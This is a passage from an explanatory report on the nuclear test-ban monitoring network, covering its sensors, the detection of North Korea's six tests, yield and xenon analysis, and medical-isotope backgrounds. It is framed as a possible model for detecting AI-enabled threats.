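# The nuclear test-ban monitoring network as a model for detecting AI-enabled threats

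## The nuclear test ban and its sensor network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To check that states comply, the signatories have spent three decades building the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound sensors and air samplers. The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. A preparatory commission in Vienna builds and runs it. The commission is already called the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), after the body that will eventually replace it.

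The network detects nuclear tests by the traces they leave in rock, water and air, without watching people. This makes it a natural source of ideas for detecting dangers that artificial intelligence (AI) creates or worsens, such as hidden AI data centers, engineered pathogens or software agents that attack computer systems. But much of the network's success depends on features of nuclear explosions that other dangers may not share.

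### A treaty that is not in force

The test ban prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, in any environment and for any purpose, military or not, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, the CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since.

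The treaty has never taken legal effect, though. Its second annex names 44 states, and it enters into force only 180 days after all of them have ratified it. The negotiators listed the states that formally took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and also appeared on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with power or research reactors. Having a reactor was a rough proxy for being able to build a bomb. This rule meant the treaty could not take effect without the states that mattered most, but it also allowed any one of the 44 to block it.

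Nine of them have either not ratified the treaty or revoked their ratification. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. Floyd put the number of signatories at 188 of a possible 196 in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), and Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the number of full parties to 179. Floyd treats a signature by itself as a commitment not to test, but that commitment seems weak in some cases, since the United States and Russia, both signatories, threatened to resume testing in late 2025.

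The network runs anyway because in November 1996 the signatories gave the commission the job of having the verification system ready on the day the treaty takes effect. That requires building the 321 stations and learning to operate them beforehand, so the mandate includes "provisional operation" of the stations and of the data center in Vienna. The provisional phase has now lasted almost thirty years. It had cost the equivalent of about $3.1 billion by the end of the 2025 budget year, about 80% of it for verification. The commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, but in November 2026 about 250 experts gathered in the Namibian desert to rehearse such a visit.

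Some governments that have withheld or revoked ratification of the treaty have still built stations for its network. Russia finished the last of the 32 facilities on its territory in December 2023, shortly after revoking its ratification, as Floyd discusses with Elena Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. China had an infrasound station certified in 2025, and the United States completed its set of infrasound stations in 2026. These governments plausibly want the data whatever they think of the treaty.

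### What the stations measure

An explosion puts energy into whatever medium surrounds it, and the network has sensors for each one. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* shows a planned 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. These measure shock waves in the ground, where every nuclear test since 1996 has taken place. The primary stations send their recordings continuously, and the auxiliary stations send segments when the data center requests them.

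Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover all the oceans because a deep layer of seawater traps sound and carries it for thousands of kilometers. Six stations have microphones that hang in this layer, and the other five use seismometers near the shore to detect the sound when it strikes land. Sixty infrasound stations record pressure waves in the air at frequencies too low for humans to hear.

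All of these sensors can show that something released a lot of energy at a certain place and time, but not that the source was nuclear. To help establish that, the network has 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles. Forty of them are also meant to have equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases, chiefly xenon, because gas can seep out of an underground cavity even when the particles stay trapped. The 16 laboratories help identify the radioactive substances in the samples.

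The table compares the planned network with the network as it stood on 31 December 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A station is certified once it meets the commission's technical specifications. The last column, taken from the background document, shows the average share of data that the certified stations delivered in 2024.

| Type | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
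|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide (particles) | 80 | 73 | 95.5% |
| All stations | 321 | 293 | – |
| Noble gas systems at radionuclide stations | 40 | 26 | 87.3% |
| Laboratories (certified for particles) | 16 | 14 | – |

The count of certified stations overstates what is running on a given day, as the hydroacoustic stations show. In June 2017 the CTBTO certified the eleventh station, at the Crozet Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, and announced that this part of the network was complete. But half of the station at Diego Garcia, in the middle of the same ocean, had been out of service for three years. A cable fault about 190 kilometers from shore had cut off its northern group of microphones in March 2014, as Haralabus described on a CTBTO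 conference poster. Engineers repaired the fault in July 2026, and the network then reached full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

Another gap closed on 5 October 2026, when the CTBTO certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station, an American research base near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. A team from the University of Alaska Fairbanks had shipped about eight tons of instruments and supplies there, including 7,000 pounds of batteries. Resupplying fuel is hard at Palmer, so the station runs on solar panels and batteries, with half the power that other sites use. Every station must be online 98% of the time, according to Alaska Native News. None of the 2024 averages in the table reaches that level, though they may not measure quite the same thing as the requirement.

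### From the station to the capitals

Each station sends its recordings in near real time to the International Data Centre in Vienna, over a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links. Software there picks out signals at each station and looks for sets of signals whose arrival times fit a single event. Analysts then review the software's list of events, discard those whose signals are inconsistent, and publish the rest in the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Radionuclide samples are analysed separately, alongside weather data that help to work out where the air came from.

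In 2025 the signatories' technical working group approved a program called NET-VISA as the analysts' new starting point. The CTBTO describes it as Bayesian, meaning that it weighs each possible event against a prior expectation. How seriously to take an alarm likewise depends on how likely the event was beforehand.

The data center sends both the raw recordings and its own bulletins back to the member states, about 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. By then, about 2,000 authorized users in 153 states could look at the data, while another 34 signatories had no access yet. The member states, not the data center, decide whether an event broke the treaty, so the CTBTO doesn't have to accuse its own members. Sharing the recordings also lets a small country check a large country's claim against the same data the large country has. It could not do this with another government's "national technical means",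 the satellites, sensors and signals intelligence that a state owns and keeps to itself.

### The 500-ton threshold

A network's detection threshold is the smallest event it can reliably detect. Floyd puts the IMS's threshold at 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. He told Chernenko that the original goal was 1,000 tons and that the 500-ton threshold holds anywhere in the world. If so, 500 tons is the threshold where the network's coverage is worst, and the threshold is presumably lower in regions with many stations.

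The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the network cannot detect the smallest ones. Floyd expects it to become more sensitive but said that it will never register explosions close to zero yield, because it was not designed to. Below the detection threshold, the treaty relies on confidence-building measures, on states asking each other for explanations and, as a last resort, on inspections, which cannot take place until the treaty enters into force. A state can also try to keep the signal from a larger explosion below the threshold, for instance by setting it off in a large cavity that muffles the seismic waves.

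### Traces instead of people

A government could also enforce a ban on nuclear tests by reading weapons scientists' mail, following their travel, tracking who buys drilling equipment and paying informants. Intelligence agencies do things of this kind, and it can reveal a test before it happens. The IMS does none of this. Its seismometers record ground motion, and nobody can use that record to find out what a particular engineer said or bought.

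The network's approach can be called artifact-level sensing, a descriptive label and not an established technical term. It means looking for a dangerous object or event by its physical traces instead of observing people. The difference is clearest when the system makes a mistake. If the network mistakes an earthquake for a test, a government has to answer questions about a site, whereas a mistake by a system that watches people harms an individual, who may never learn why. The approach is limited because physical sensors cannot detect plans, intentions or blueprints before someone physically acts on them.

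The network also picks up events it was not built to detect, including earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and whale song. In November 2017 the Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared in the South Atlantic with 44 people aboard. Two hydroacoustic stations, near Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands, had recorded a short, sharp underwater sound in the area, and the CTBTO gave the location to Argentina. Searchers found the wreck a year later. This use of the data was humane, but it also shows that sensors that do not monitor people can still collect sensitive information, such as the location of a destroyed warship, which a navy might sometimes prefer to keep secret.

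The network's data has uses beyond detecting nuclear tests, and these help most in sustaining support for it. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed agreements to use the data for tsunami warning, and 28 research contracts gave scientists free access to specific recordings. A country with no nuclear ambitions or nuclear neighbors still benefits, which presumably makes it easier to keep hosting and funding stations for a treaty that is not in force.

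### What an alarm is worth

Going from a sensor signal to an accusation against a government takes several separate judgments, and a network can be good at one and poor at the next. Detection is establishing that an event took place. Discrimination is deciding which kind of source produced the signal, such as an earthquake, a mine blast, or a nuclear explosion. Attribution is deciding who is responsible. For an underground test, attribution takes little extra work, since a state controls its own territory and the location usually shows which state was responsible. An explosion over the open ocean would be much harder to attribute.

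A false alarm is a harmless event reported as the event sought. Because harmless events are so common, even an accurate method can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the data center lists 35,000 events a year (a number for illustration, not an official count) and the method for telling explosions from everything else misjudges 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce 35 false alarms a year. There have been fewer than a dozen real tests in thirty years, or at most about 0.4 a year. Even if the method never missed a real test, an alarm would be about 88 times as likely to be false as true.

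The general rule behind this is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is the case divided by the probability that it is not. The prior odds of a real test, before anyone looks at the signal, are 0.4 to 35,000 here, or about 1 to 87,500. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this signal from a real test divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless event. In the example, it is 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of about 1 to 88, so an alarm is still probably false.

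More evidence can reverse this conclusion, because likelihood ratios multiply. If a radionuclide station downwind then detects xenon, and that reading is also 1,000 times as likely after a test as without one, the odds rise to about 11 to 1 in favor of a test. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence fail independently. A second seismic method that misclassifies the same unusual earthquakes as the first adds much less than its own error rate suggests. This is a large part of the case for using four kinds of sensor rather than just more seismometers. The prior odds of a test also vary from event to event, and are far higher for a tremor beneath a known test site than for one in an ordinary earthquake zone.

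### Seven questions for any other danger

Whether a similar network could detect something other than a nuclear test depends on a few properties, most of which are favorable in the nuclear case.

1. Does the dangerous act itself make the signature, meaning the measurable trace? A nuclear explosion cannot happen without releasing energy, so a tester can weaken the signal but cannot do without it. A signature that merely tends to accompany the act is easier to engineer away.

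2. Is the signature large at a distance? If it is, a few hundred stations can cover the planet and most of them can stand outside the suspect's territory. Microphones near Wake Island in the Pacific have picked up eruptions of Kadovar, a small volcano in Papua New Guinea about 3,500 kilometers away. If the signature fades within meters, the sensor has to be in the building, and somebody has to let it in.

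3. How many harmless sources resemble it? This sets the prior odds. Earthquakes and mine blasts resemble explosions to a seismometer, and medical isotope production releases the same kind of xenon as a test. An effort to map that xenon background has been going since 2008, with European Union money, and is still not finished.

4. How many actors could produce it? Only governments have ever tested nuclear weapons, and only a few of them. With a short list of suspects, location plus a little politics will often do for attribution. With thousands of capable companies or individuals it will not.

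5. What does hiding it cost? A tester who wants to stay below 500 tons has to accept a very small explosion or dig a very large hole. Evasion that is expensive, or that spoils the purpose of the act, is itself a kind of success for the network.

6. Does detection come in time? Seismic waves cross the globe in minutes. Xenon may take days or weeks to drift to a station.

7. Will states host the sensors and share the data? So far 89 states have agreed to be hosts on paper, of which 50 had signed a detailed agreement or arrangement with the CTBTO by the end of 2025. A host also has its hand on the plug, and can stop a station from reporting.

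The nuclear case is most forgiving on timing, because a test is evidence of a weapons program rather than the catastrophe the treaty's supporters ultimately fear, which is the use of such weapons in war. Tests have done real harm of their own. The Korea Times reported that Tina Cordova, speaking at the United Nations in 2026, described five generations of her family living with radiation exposure that began with the first atomic explosion in New Mexico in 1945. But between a test and a nuclear war, other governments normally have time to protest, impose sanctions, negotiate or arm themselves. Nearly all of those responses remain open even if governments learn about the test an hour or three weeks late. If the first detectable event were already the disaster, an equally effective network would mostly be useful for finding out what had happened.

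## How North Korea's six nuclear tests were detected

North Korea is the only country to have openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. It did so six times between 2006 and 2017, each time underground at Punggye-ri, a site in the mountains of its northeast. Almost everything known about how the IMS performs against real nuclear tests comes from these six explosions.

The table below gives the CTBTO data center's magnitude for each test and the area within which the center placed it, both taken from *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021). The yields, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), are 2018 estimates by Yao and colleagues, reproduced on the web page *North Korea Nuclear Tests*. The station counts come from the CTBTO's pages on the individual tests, such as *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) and *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test*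 (2016). (DPRK is short for North Korea's official name.) The xenon column also draws on Fedchenko's chapter *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Test | Body-wave magnitude | Yield, kilotons | IMS stations recording it | Area of uncertainty, km² | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | 0.48 | 22 | 880 | Found in Canada after two weeks |
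| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 7.7 ± 2.0 | 61 | 265 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 13.5 ± 4.1 | 96 | 180 | Found in Japan and Russia after eight weeks |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.81 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | 77 | 193 | Raised level in Japan after six weeks, inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 18.0 ± 5.9 | over 100 | 153 | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 109.4 ± 48.6 | 134 | 109 | Inconclusive |

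More stations generally detected the larger tests, and the data center could locate those tests more precisely. Xenon detections didn't follow this pattern. A station in Canada picked up a clear trace of xenon from the smallest test, but the CTBTO couldn't firmly link any xenon to the largest.

### From blast to finding in 2013

The third test took place at 02:57:51 Coordinated Universal Time on 12 February 2013. According to the CTBTO (2013), member states received the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded the explosion.

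The analysts in Vienna sent out their Reviewed Event Bulletin by about 17:00 the next day, some 38 hours after the explosion, according to the CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). The treaty gives them 48 hours from the end of the day of the event. By 15 February they had narrowed the location to within about 8 kilometers.

On 12 March the CTBTO reported that its stations had still found no xenon gas from the test. Between 7 and 9 April, three air samples at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometers from the test site, contained an unusual combination of two xenon isotopes. Two samples from Ussuriysk in Russia on 12 and 13 April contained lower levels. The CTBTO announced the finding on 23 April, ten weeks after the test.

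It took less than two days to establish that something had exploded at the test site, and ten weeks to find physical evidence that the explosion was nuclear. The UN Security Council held urgent consultations straight away, without waiting for that evidence, because North Korea had itself declared the test. If North Korea had claimed to be blasting a tunnel for a dam, the ten-week delay would have been a much bigger problem.

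### Location from arrival times

A seismic event has four unknowns: its latitude, longitude, depth and starting time. Each station contributes one equation:

arrival time = origin time + travel time from source to station

The travel time depends on distance and depth, and seismologists have tabulated it from many earlier earthquakes. A computer guesses the four unknowns, calculates when the wave should have reached each station, and adjusts the guess until the calculated and recorded times differ as little as possible. In principle this takes four stations, or three if the analyst fixes the depth at the surface. The data center also requires at least three primary stations before it accepts an event into its reviewed bulletin. Kitov and colleagues explain that this rule comes from long experience of how often software combines unrelated signals into an event that never happened.

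The two IMS stations closest to Punggye-ri are at Ussuriysk, about 410 kilometers to the northeast, and Wonju, South Korea, about 440 kilometers to the south. Both are arrays, or groups of seismometers that work together. For the five tests from 2009 onward, the seismic waves reached the two arrays between 5.175 and 5.5 seconds apart.

Because the arrays lie on nearly opposite sides of the site, moving the source one kilometer toward one of them shortens that path by a kilometer and lengthens the other by about as much. The waves travel at about 8 kilometers per second, so the gap between arrival times changes by a quarter of a second. The spread of 0.325 seconds among the five tests therefore corresponds to about 1.3 kilometers along the line between the arrays. This is consistent with *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (Kitov and Rozhkov, 2017), which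 found that the five took place within 1.5 kilometers of one another. Moving the source east or west changes both paths by similar amounts, so the gap gives almost no information about east–west position, which has to come from stations in other directions.

The travel-time tables are averages, and the actual rock along a path can make a wave arrive slightly earlier or later than the tables indicate. More stations, spread around the source, help average out these errors. The IMS had 89 seismic stations at the time of the first test, 130 at the second and 160 at the third, and the later explosions were also larger, so more stations could detect them. The area of uncertainty therefore shrank from 880 square kilometers in 2006 to 109 in 2017. The treaty would limit an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometers, so even the 2006 location would have been precise enough for an inspection if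 the treaty had been in force.

Seismologists can locate an event much more precisely by comparing it with another at nearly the same place. They slide one recording along the other and measure how closely the wave shapes match, a method called waveform cross-correlation. The waves from both events have crossed almost the same rock, so most of the travel-time errors cancel. Kitov and colleagues put the resulting accuracy for the North Korean tests at better than 100 meters, relative to an earlier test. If a country used a new site, there would be no similar recording to compare with.

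### Explosion or earthquake

Depth can quickly rule out an explosion. Many earthquakes start tens or even hundreds of kilometers down, where nobody can put a bomb. A shallow source is less conclusive, because some earthquakes, mine blasts and mine collapses are also shallow. Fedchenko lists three signs that the 2017 event was an explosion: its depth of less than one kilometer, the shape of its waves, and its location within a few hundred meters of earlier tests. The location raises the prior odds of an explosion but isn't a property of the signal.

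Seismologists distinguish shallow earthquakes from explosions by how each moves the rock. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, producing strong compressional waves, or P waves, in which the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively stronger shear waves, or S waves, in which the rock moves sideways.

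To distinguish distant explosions from earthquakes, seismologists compare two magnitudes. The body-wave magnitude, mb, measures P waves that have passed through the Earth's interior. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, measures slower waves that travel along the surface, which earthquakes generate more effectively than explosions do. For the same mb, an explosion tends to have a lower Ms than an earthquake. The 2013 test had an mb of 4.92 and an Ms of 3.95, and across the five tests from 2009 onward, mb exceeded Ms by about 0.9 to 1.2. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so a difference of one unit means a tenfold difference in wave amplitude.

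This comparison was impossible for the 2006 test because its surface waves were too weak to measure. The 2009 signals were clearly explosion-like but also had "certain earthquake-like traits", according to the CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009).

For small events, the best evidence comes from stations a few hundred kilometers away, where analysts can compare P and S waves. Kitov and Rozhkov did this for the six tests and for six small aftershocks that followed the last two. They filtered the recordings into several frequency bands and divided the strength of the P waves by the strength of a shear wave that travels through the Earth's crust. At high frequencies, this ratio was higher for the explosions than for the aftershocks. With data from three stations combined, the two groups were more than ten standard deviations apart at frequencies above 4 hertz.

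Kitov and Rozhkov call the chance of confusing the two groups negligible. That seems right for these groups, but there were only twelve events, all from the same small area, and they warn against applying the result directly to ordinary earthquakes there. Twelve events are also too few to measure a tiny error rate by counting mistakes, so the estimate depends on assuming that unobserved events would follow the same statistical distribution. An unusual earthquake might not.

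The network recorded a second event 8.5 minutes after the 2017 test, at about the same place and two magnitude units smaller. This was a practical trial of these methods, because the event could have been another, smaller test. The CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) says it was not an explosion, and an update from April 2018 describes growing evidence that the underground cavity had collapsed. The Seismological Society of America reported that researchers led by Lian-Feng Zhao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, using data from 255 stations, many of them outside the IMS, also found that the events after the main blast were not nuclear explosions. Satellite radar showed that the peak of the mountain had sunk, which offered some independent support.

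### From magnitude to yield

For an explosion packed tightly into hard rock, a standard rule of thumb is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y)

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Seismologists derived this from Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan. It works reasonably well from about one kiloton up to a few hundred, provided that the rock is similar and the explosion is not muffled. Solving for the yield gives

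Y = 10^((mb − 4.45) / 0.75)

The 2017 test had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 6.07, so the exponent is 1.62 / 0.75 = 2.16 and the yield is 10^2.16, or about 145 kilotons. This is close to the US government's estimate of 140 kilotons and the Norwegian estimate of 120. Swedish and Chinese researchers each independently estimated 100 to 200 kilotons.

The close match is partly luck. For the September 2016 test, the same formula gives only 7 kilotons, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea Nuclear Weapons Activity* (2017) cites an estimate of 10 to 20, and Yao and colleagues estimated 18. For the 2009 test, it gives 1.2 kilotons, compared with 7.7 in the table and "a few kilotons" in Open Nuclear Network's *Backgrounder*. The formula's results are probably low partly because North Korea buried these tests deeply for their size (690 meters in 2009), and a deeper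 explosion of the same yield tends to produce a weaker signal. The CTBTO's magnitudes also tend to be lower than some other agencies'.

Each extra 0.1 in magnitude raises the estimated yield by 36%. The CTBTO's first automatic magnitude for the 2017 test was 5.8, which implies a yield of 63 kilotons, less than half the yield from the revised magnitude. Fedchenko found that six agencies put the magnitude between 5.7 and 6.3, which the formula converts to yields of 46 to 290 kilotons. Published yield estimates ranged more widely, from 50 kilotons to a megaton.

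Geology adds another error that more stations can't remove. Under the US test site in Nevada, hotter rock absorbs more of the waves' energy, so the constant in the formula is about 0.4 lower and the same magnitude means about 3.4 times the yield. At a site with no data from earlier explosions, outside estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

### Why seismology can't show that an explosion was nuclear

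A thousand tons of conventional explosive, fired all at once, would shake the ground in much the same way as a one-kiloton nuclear device.

There was little doubt that the 2017 explosion was nuclear, since nobody could plausibly have put 140,000 tons of TNT inside a mountain. In 2006, however, the yield was so low that many people wondered whether the explosion had been nuclear at all. Unfortunately, this ambiguity is greatest for small explosions, which are also the hardest for the seismic network to detect.

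Seismology reveals even less about a weapon's design. North Korea described the 2017 device as a hydrogen bomb, and most commentators found this plausible. But Fedchenko points out that a simple fission bomb could also have produced an explosion of that size, since the United States tested one of about 500 kilotons in 1952. Telling the two designs apart would require radioactive debris, and none was available.

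Radioactive xenon is good evidence of a nuclear explosion because splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces it, while chemical explosives don't. But reactors and medical isotope factories release the same gas, so *Innovative concept for a major breakthrough in atmospheric radioactive xenon detection*, a paper on a new xenon detector, goes too far in calling xenon detections "undisputable evidence" of a nuclear test.

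In 2013 the ratio of two xenon isotopes helped to date the fission that produced them, because the isotopes decay at different rates. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity every 5.25 days, and xenon-131m every 11.84 days. Over 55 days, xenon-133 falls to about 1/1,400 of its starting level and xenon-131m to 1/25, so this decay alone raises the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 about 57-fold. The CTBTO found that the ratio at Takasaki was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier, and the test had taken place 55 days earlier.

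After the eight-week delay, practically nothing was left of two other useful isotopes, which have half-lives of 2.2 days and about 9 hours. AFP's *First radioactive traces from N. Korea nuke test* (2013) reported that the finding also couldn't show whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium.

The 2009 test should have been an easier case than the 2006 test because the explosion was larger and the network had 22 noble gas systems running instead of 10. Some of the new systems were much nearer, in China, Japan and Russia, according to the CTBTO's *2009 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2009). The CTBTO used weather data to predict that any escaping xenon would reach its first stations between 1 and 3 June, about a week after the test.

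No station detected radioactive gas from the explosion. *The North Korean nuclear test*, a Duck of Minerva blog post, quotes a report that seismologists at a scientific meeting in Vienna soon afterward still said the explosion was almost certainly nuclear. Most likely the rock trapped the gas, or held it until too little was left to detect.

Only two of the six tests, those of 2006 and 2013, produced a fairly clear xenon detection. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that an explosion was not nuclear. If one nuclear test in three produces a clear detection, the probability of not getting one is about 0.67 after a nuclear test and close to 1 after a chemical explosion, a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Odds of 10 to 1 in favor of a nuclear test would fall only to almost 7 to 1. Six tests are far too few to establish the real detection rate, but it would have to be much higher for a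 missing detection to be strong evidence against a nuclear test.

### Tracing the gas to its source

Atmospheric transport modeling links a gas reading to its source. Forward modeling starts with an assumed release and uses weather data to calculate where the wind would carry it. After the 2006 test, forward modeling predicted that xenon would reach Yellowknife in northern Canada, 7,500 kilometers away, with peaks on 23 and 27 October. The station there recorded two peaks, on 21 and 25 October, as the CTBTO specialists Saey, Becker and Wotawa described in 2007.

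The three specialists found that the model predicted a double peak even when they delayed the release by up to two days. They concluded that mountains in Alaska and northern Canada had probably shaped the pattern. The double peak therefore supported the general route of the gas, but they could infer little from it about exactly when the gas had escaped. Backward calculations then helped them rule out known sources closer to the station.

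Backward modeling is more useful when nobody knows the source. De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2018), in *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test*, applied it to the 2013 readings:

1. They followed the air in each sample backward through the weather records. This gave them, for every place and time, the amount by which a release there would have raised the reading.
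2. They divided the map into boxes and treated each box in turn as the only source. For each box, they calculated the pattern of releases that would best reproduce the readings.
3. They scored how badly the best result still missed the actual readings. Samples with no xenon counted too, since they can rule out places from which the wind would have brought gas.
4. They repeated the calculation with 51 slightly different versions of the weather, to see which candidate regions depended on small errors in the wind data.

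Two regions fitted the xenon readings well, one that included the North Korean test site and one near the border between China and Mongolia. The more likely source depended on how much weight the researchers gave to very low readings, where civilian xenon could make up most of the sample. Giving those readings a lot of weight favored the border region, while giving them little favored the test site. The boxes in the detailed map were also half a degree (around 50 kilometers) wide, far coarser than the seismic location.

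The gas alone would thus have left real doubt about where it came from. The case for a North Korean nuclear test combines it with seismometer records of an explosion at one of the two candidate places, at about the right time for the age of the xenon.

The January 2016 test shows that gas evidence can be consistent with a nuclear test and still be weak. Five consecutive samples at Takasaki contained raised levels of xenon-133 about six weeks after the explosion. In *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, De Meutter, Camps and colleagues (2017) concluded that a late release from Punggye-ri could explain the samples, and that no single civilian source operating normally could. But this conclusion depends on their cap on civilian releases, which was a tenth of the limit they allowed for the test site. With the higher limit, a release from anywhere in a long band from North Korea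 through northeastern China into Russia could also explain the samples, although they knew of no civilian source there that could release so much.

There was also no second isotope from which to date the release. Calculations suggested that xenon-131m would have been too faint to detect, so its absence isn't evidence for or against a test. The CTBTO called the readings "not conclusive", which seems fair.

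These late readings also suggest that a country that tests a weapon has some influence over the evidence. Gas can escape when air pressure drops, as it did around the likely release times in 2013 and 2016, but also when workers open a tunnel. A government that wanted to avoid detection could leave the tunnels sealed for a few months while the xenon decayed.

### What six detections out of six prove

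Supporters of the treaty often cite this record. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Verification and Monitoring* presents the detection of all six tests as strong support for ratification. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* makes the narrower claim that the IMS detected all of North Korea's "declared" tests.

The tally counts only declared tests. North Korea wanted the world to know about its explosions, and announced the first one six days ahead. A secret test by any country that the network missed would not appear in the tally, because nobody would know to count it. The score of six out of six could therefore have been lower only if the network had missed an explosion that North Korea itself had publicized.

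Six tests are a small sample. If the network detected only 61% of all tests, it would still have about a 5% chance of detecting six in a row. The sample is also unrepresentative. All six tests took place at one site, which analysts were watching closely after the first. By the yields in the table, the last five were between 15 and 220 times the 500-ton detection threshold. A government that wanted to hide a test would make it much smaller or muffle it.

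The record is still useful evidence about secret tests, because seismic waves travel through the ground in the same way whether or not a government announces the test. In 2009 and 2013, the data center sent out its first estimates before North Korea said anything. The 2006 test is the most informative of the six. It was close to the 500-ton threshold and only about 60% of the network was running, yet more than 20 stations recorded it, including one in South America. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the network would detect a secret test of several kilotons if no one tried to muffle it, though the record is much weaker evidence that it would detect one of 100 tons.

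Kitov and colleagues searched for hidden events more directly. They used known aftershocks of the last two tests as templates and looked for matches in the two nearest arrays' recordings from January 2009 to September 2016. The only previously unreported events they found at the site were a handful of small ones, including three on 25 May 2014, 467 days after the third test. All of them resembled the known aftershocks, and Kitov and colleagues think the largest came from collapsing cavities.

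This is only limited evidence against small secret tests at Punggye-ri, because templates made from aftershocks are best at finding other aftershocks. A small explosion would have a different wave shape, so the search might be less sensitive to one. The method also needs earlier events from the same place, so it can't be used to detect a country's first test at a new site.

The network also has to distinguish harmless events from nuclear tests. Two small tremors in northern Iran in October 2024 raised the question of a nuclear test, and the CTBTO's analysis identified them as natural. Xyoli Pérez Campos, who directs the IMS, described the case in the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025). She added that a complete and well-run network gives "the certainty" that "no tests go undetected". For the smallest explosions, her claim is stronger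 than even Floyd's.

### From location to responsibility

Locating each explosion left little doubt about who was responsible. Even in 2006, the estimated location covered 880 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of about 17 kilometers, and Punggye-ri is more than 50 kilometers from the nearest border. An underground test also requires a tunnel or shaft hundreds of meters deep, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and months of work at the site. A government that controls its territory would almost certainly notice this work, so it must have either carried out the test or allowed it.

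The treaty makes this distinction less important because it requires members to refrain from carrying out nuclear explosions and to prevent them anywhere under their control, so a member state couldn't excuse one by blaming a rogue general.

The location of North Korea's tests identified the government responsible because the weapon, the people who set it off and their government were all in the same country. This inference would be weaker if the area of uncertainty around the location crossed a border, or if a government had lost control of the region. If someone could cause the damage remotely, using equipment in another country, an equally precise location might well lead investigators to the wrong government.

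## Telling a nuclear test from medical isotope production

Most of the radioactive xenon that the network's stations collect comes from plants that make isotopes for hospital scans. Their emissions could have made xenon useless as a signature of nuclear tests but haven't, largely because there are so few big plants that scientists could list them, put instruments in some of their chimneys and ask the owners to release less.

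### How isotope plants release xenon

Doctors use technetium-99m in about 80% of diagnostic nuclear medicine procedures, or more than 30 million a year, according to *Emissions from Fission-Based Medical Isotope Production and their Effects on the International Monitoring System* (Bowyer, 2014). Technetium-99m comes from the decay of molybdenum-99. Both decay too quickly to stockpile, so plants have to keep making molybdenum-99.

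Medical isotope producers usually put uranium targets in a reactor for a short time and dissolve them as soon as possible afterward, which releases the xenon produced by fission. This resembles a leaky underground test, where the fission is also brief and the gas can escape soon afterward. A power reactor splits far more atoms, but its sealed fuel rods hold most of the xenon while it decays.

The negotiators of the 1990s knew that some xenon came from civilian sources, but nobody had studied the amounts closely. According to *The influence of radiopharmaceutical isotope production on the global radioxenon background* (Saey 2009), experts long assumed that power plants were the main emitters. Then *Implications of Xe-emissions from medical isotope production* (Riechmann and Kalinowski 2008) estimated that a single isotope plant could release as much xenon-133 in a year as all the world's reactors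 together. *STAX Project* (Auer, Hellman and Rizescu 2021) put the total from the major isotope plants at about ten times that from all nuclear power plants.

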